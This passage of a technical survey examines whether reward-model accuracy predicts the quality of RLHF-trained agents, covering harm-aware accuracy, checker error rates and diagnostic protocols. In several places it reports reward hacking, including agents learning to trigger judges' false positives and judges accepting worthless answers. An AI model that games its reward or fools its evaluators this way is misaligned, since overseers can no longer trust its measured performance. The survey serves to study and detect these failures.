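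*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that the best language models came from reward models of moderate accuracy, not from the most accurate ones. It scored the language models with other reward models, chosen for their high accuracy on each task. The paper attributes the result to more stable training with moderately accurate reward models, based on how the KL divergence from the starting policy changed during training. The same caution applies here, because a language model can also lose points by learning preferences that the scoring model does not reward.

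#### The training budget

Malik and colleagues tried several settings for many of their reward models and reported the best checkpoint. This gives agents that learn slowly time to catch up and hides any later decline, so it probably makes decent reward models look more alike. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, every agent trained for two passes over the same prompts. A short training run of fixed length favours reward models that improve the agent quickly, regardless of how the agent would have done with more training.

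#### The agent

Training with the reward model InternLM2-1.8B raised the true reward of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 0.220 but lowered that of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, by 1.945. Most of the other reward models raised the smaller model's true reward by about 0.4. InternLM2-1.8B's accuracy was 82.8% in both cases because it was tested on the same pairs. Any measure that ignores the agent would give the same prediction for both agents, so it would be wrong about at least one. Razin and colleagues had already argued that accuracy alone does not determine how well an agent learns from a reward model, partly because the spread of the reward model's scores over the agent's outputs also matters.

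#### Answer checkers

Research on automatic answer checking has found similar results. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made an agent worse than it was at the start, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In other comparisons, accuracy predicted the agent's performance less well. A checker that marked maths answers far more accurately than a standard rule-based one improved the trained agent by only 0.8 points. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on the original RewardBench than specialised reward models but trained better agents.

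### Control and robotics

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* reports both label accuracy and task success for a simulated robot arm. In its method, RL-SaLLM-F, the language model GPT-4o-mini provides the comparisons and the extra generated episodes mentioned earlier. GPT-4o-mini compares each pair of short movements in both orders, and the method discards the pair if the answers conflict, which happened with more than a third of the pairs. The generated episodes are imagined movements that come closer to the goal, and the method trains the reward model to score them higher than the real ones.

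The researchers checked RL-SaLLM-F's labels against a predefined reward that measures progress on the task. In four tasks, between 65% and 72% of the labels were correct. The comparison method, PEBBLE, took its labels from the predefined reward, so all of them were correct by that standard. The agents trained with RL-SaLLM-F still did about as well overall. They did better than PEBBLE's agents at pressing a button and opening a drawer, and succeeded about as often as agents trained directly on the predefined reward. They learned more slowly on some other tasks, which the researchers attributed to wrong labels.

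The learned rewards gave a similar result. For the button task, the researchers plotted them over one expert episode and one in which the arm pressed the button and then let it spring back. PEBBLE's rewards followed the predefined reward closely, and RL-SaLLM-F's followed it less closely, although RL-SaLLM-F trained the more successful agents. Two episodes of one task are limited evidence, but the researchers offer two plausible explanations. The predefined reward may be an imperfect guide to success, or the imagined movements may have made the reward model more stable.

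If the predefined reward is an imperfect guide to success, the study uses different true rewards for the labels and the agents. A label that contradicts the predefined reward may then be right about what leads to success. Label accuracy also leaves out the imagined movements, although the reward model learned from them too.

The tests with parts of the method removed are better evidence that label accuracy and agent accuracy can rank those parts differently. In all four tasks, label accuracy was no higher without the second comparison than without the imagined movements. But removing the imagined movements hurt the agents most. Someone who judged the parts by counting wrong labels among the real pairs would therefore have picked the wrong one as more important.

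When the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with the larger GPT-4o on the drawer task, at about 20 times the price, both the labels and the agent improved. GPT-4o also wrote better imagined movements, so the better labels may not be the only reason the agent improved. Müller and Kudenko's robot-arm tasks, described earlier, showed no consistent link between better labels and better agents.

### Accuracy on the agent's own outputs

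The simplest improvement on a fixed test is to correctly label new samples of the agent's outputs throughout training and compare those labels with the reward model's. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run that used majority votes as labels, in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the assigned reward kept rising. No fixed test of the labels would have shown this fall in accuracy.

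In another cited study, a judge awarded points to medical answers for meeting listed criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not actually meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. A single measurement at the start would not have shown which judge would get worse.

Obtaining the correct labels takes the most effort. With 200 randomly chosen outputs, an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to compare two good reward models.

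### Separate error rates

Accuracy on the agent's own outputs is hard to compare over time because it also depends on the share of outputs that are right. Gupta and Joshi report both error rates for several checkers of maths answers. The table shows the accuracy these rates would give for an agent that is mostly wrong and for one that is mostly right.

| Checker | False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Accuracy, 20% of outputs right | Accuracy, 80% of outputs right |
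|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 98% | 92% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 91% | 68% |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 70% | 80% |

AceMath-7B-RM is 21 points more accurate than the language-model judge for the weak agent and 12 points less accurate for the strong one. The error rates come from different test sets, so the table doesn't compare the checkers fairly. But it does show why a fall in accuracy during training isn't enough to conclude that a reward model is deteriorating. The separate error rates show whether the model has become more lenient or stricter, or stayed the same.

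The two rates and J don't measure whether an agent could learn to trigger a false positive on purpose, so that needs a separate test. A judge with a low false positive rate on ordinary answers can still fail such a test badly. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which researchers gave language-model judges worthless answers, such as a single symbol or a stock opening line of reasoning. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%.

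### Harm-aware accuracy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* proposes a version of ranking accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to affect the agent. Suppose y⁺ is the better output in a test pair and y⁻ the worse one, and V is the average reward that the reward model assigns to the starting agent's outputs for the same prompt. Then

harm-aware accuracy = E[ 1{ r̂(y⁻) < max(r̂(y⁺), V) } ].

Ordinary ranking accuracy has r̂(y⁺) alone on the right-hand side. With the change, a pair counts as correct if the reward model ranks it correctly or if the worse output scores below the agent's average. (If a test case has several worse outputs, the highest-scoring one has to meet the condition.)

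Training raises the probability of outputs that score above the agent's current average and generally lowers that of the rest. The average rises during training, so an output that starts below it normally stays below it. If the reward model misranks two such outputs, the error is usually harmless. It can even help if the better output is only mediocre, because a high score could have led the agent to stall on that output instead of moving on to better ones.

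Take three pairs of outputs, with an average score of 5 for the starting agent:

| Pair | Score of better output | Score of worse output | Ranking accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 6 | correct | correct |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | wrong | correct |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | wrong | wrong |

Ranking accuracy is 33% and harm-aware accuracy is 67%. If a weaker agent's outputs had an average score of 3.5, the worse output in pair 2 would score above average and its probability could grow. Pair 2 would then count as wrong, and both measures would be 33%. The same reward model can therefore have different harm-aware accuracies for different agents, while its ranking accuracy on a fixed test is the same for all of them. Measuring harm-aware accuracy takes little extra computation, since the researchers estimated V from only ten outputs per prompt.

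For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using harm-aware accuracy raises the rank correlation with the increase in true reward from about 0.13 to 0.29. Training with GRM-Llama3.2-3B, the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy, produced the best agent, while training with Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B, which had the highest ranking accuracy, produced an agent that gained 26% less.

A difference of 0.16 between two correlations over 13 reward models could easily be chance. It is more convincing that harm-aware accuracy usually did better across several language models, two datasets and two choices of true reward, but the correlations in the main experiment were still below 0.4. Giving more weight to outputs the agent is likely to produce did not consistently help.

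Harm-aware accuracy also failed to predict the worst result in the study. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the reward model InternLM2-1.8B had a harm-aware accuracy of 85.0%, but the agent trained with it became much worse. At least four other reward models had lower harm-aware accuracy, between 82.2% and 84.0%, and their agents all improved.

Another limitation of harm-aware accuracy is that it is 100% whenever all the test outputs score below the agent's average, even if the reward model ranks every pair the wrong way round. A test made up of outputs from much weaker models could come close to this case, so the test outputs should be about as good as the agent's own.

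### Diagnosing a poor agent

Since no measurement of the labels predicts the agent reliably, researchers also need a way to find out what went wrong afterwards. That depends on what they recorded. Gupta and Joshi recommend a reporting protocol for training with automatic checkers, and most of it applies to learned reward models as well. These are the items that matter most for a diagnosis:

| What to record | What it helps to detect |
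|---|---|
| The exact version and settings of the reward model and, separately, of whatever grades the final agent | Differences that come from the grading and not from the agent |
| False positive and false negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the agent's own outputs at the start and end of training | Labels that get worse as the agent changes |
| Results on outputs designed to fool the reward model | False positives that the agent could learn to trigger |
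| The true reward next to the assigned reward throughout training | Reward hacking |
| The best and the final checkpoint, for several random seeds | Late collapses and lucky runs |
| Results for random rewards, for rewards based on format alone, and for more than one model family | Improvement that has nothing to do with the labels |

#### Train an agent on the true reward

If a true reward exists, the most useful control is an agent trained on it with the same algorithm and budget. If that agent also does badly, better labels alone won't fix the problem, and the cause is more likely to be exploration, the algorithm or too little training. In Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task, most of the shortfall also appeared in the agent trained on the true reward.

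If the control does well and the original agent doesn't, the reward model is the likely cause. If both do well, the labels may still be poor, especially with a stored dataset, where agents trained on random or constant rewards can also succeed.

An agent trained on a learned reward can outperform the control when the true reward gives feedback only at the end of an episode, because the learned reward can give it at every step.

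#### Check whether the assigned reward rose

If the assigned reward stayed flat, the agent never learned to earn it. The rewards may have been too rare or too similar, or the learning algorithm may have failed. The labels could still be perfectly accurate.

If the assigned reward rose and the true reward did not, the reward model was rewarding the wrong thing. Whether the gap between them grows matters more than its size, and a gap that keeps widening is a sign of reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on separate tests hardly changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps. The agent was benefiting from mistakes in the tests without learning to exploit them.

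A sharper test is to score both the control agent and the original agent with the reward model. If the control agent scores higher, the original training failed to find behaviour that the reward model rewards more. If the worse agent scores higher, the reward model is at fault, as it was in the robot tasks of Tien and colleagues.

#### Relabel the final agent's episodes

The next step is to draw a random sample of the final agent's episodes, find their true rewards, and compare the error rates with those on the starting agent's episodes. There are several possible results:

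- If the false positive rate has risen, training has moved the agent towards behaviour that the reward model misjudges. Reading the wrongly rewarded episodes often reveals what they share, such as a phrase or a trick, and new labels should concentrate on it.
- If the error rates are about the same as at the start but higher than on the original test set, that test did not represent the task, and the reward model was never as good as it seemed.
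- If the labels are nearly all correct and the agent is still poor, it is probably failing and rightly earning nothing. The errors that matter may then be on good behaviour that it never learned. Relabelling the control agent's episodes, or any other known good ones, will show whether the reward model wrongly rejects them.

The true labels have to come from a source that the agent has not learned to fool. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which agents trained with reasoning models as judges also fooled the stronger judge that the researchers used as the true standard.

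A judge can also label answers correctly according to the wrong criteria. In the medical study, even after the model was trained with the strong judge, judges who did not use the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A more accurate judge can't fix this, because the criteria need to change.

#### Train a fresh agent

The last step is to freeze the reward model and use it to train several new agents from scratch. If they succeed where the original failed, the original agent probably had an unlucky run or learned from an early, inaccurate version of a reward model that was still being trained. If they fail where the original succeeded, the reward model works only alongside the agent it was trained with, as happened earlier with games and simulated robots. When some succeed and others fail, a single run is weak evidence about the reward model, and the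 spread should be reported with the average.

A reward model intended for sharing needs the same test with other starting models. If it fails with one of them, as InternLM2-1.8B did, its accuracy elsewhere does not justify continuing to use it with that starting model. Malik and colleagues recommend reusing the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of the finished model. This means training a new reward model from the agent's own model family, on prompts like those the agent will see.
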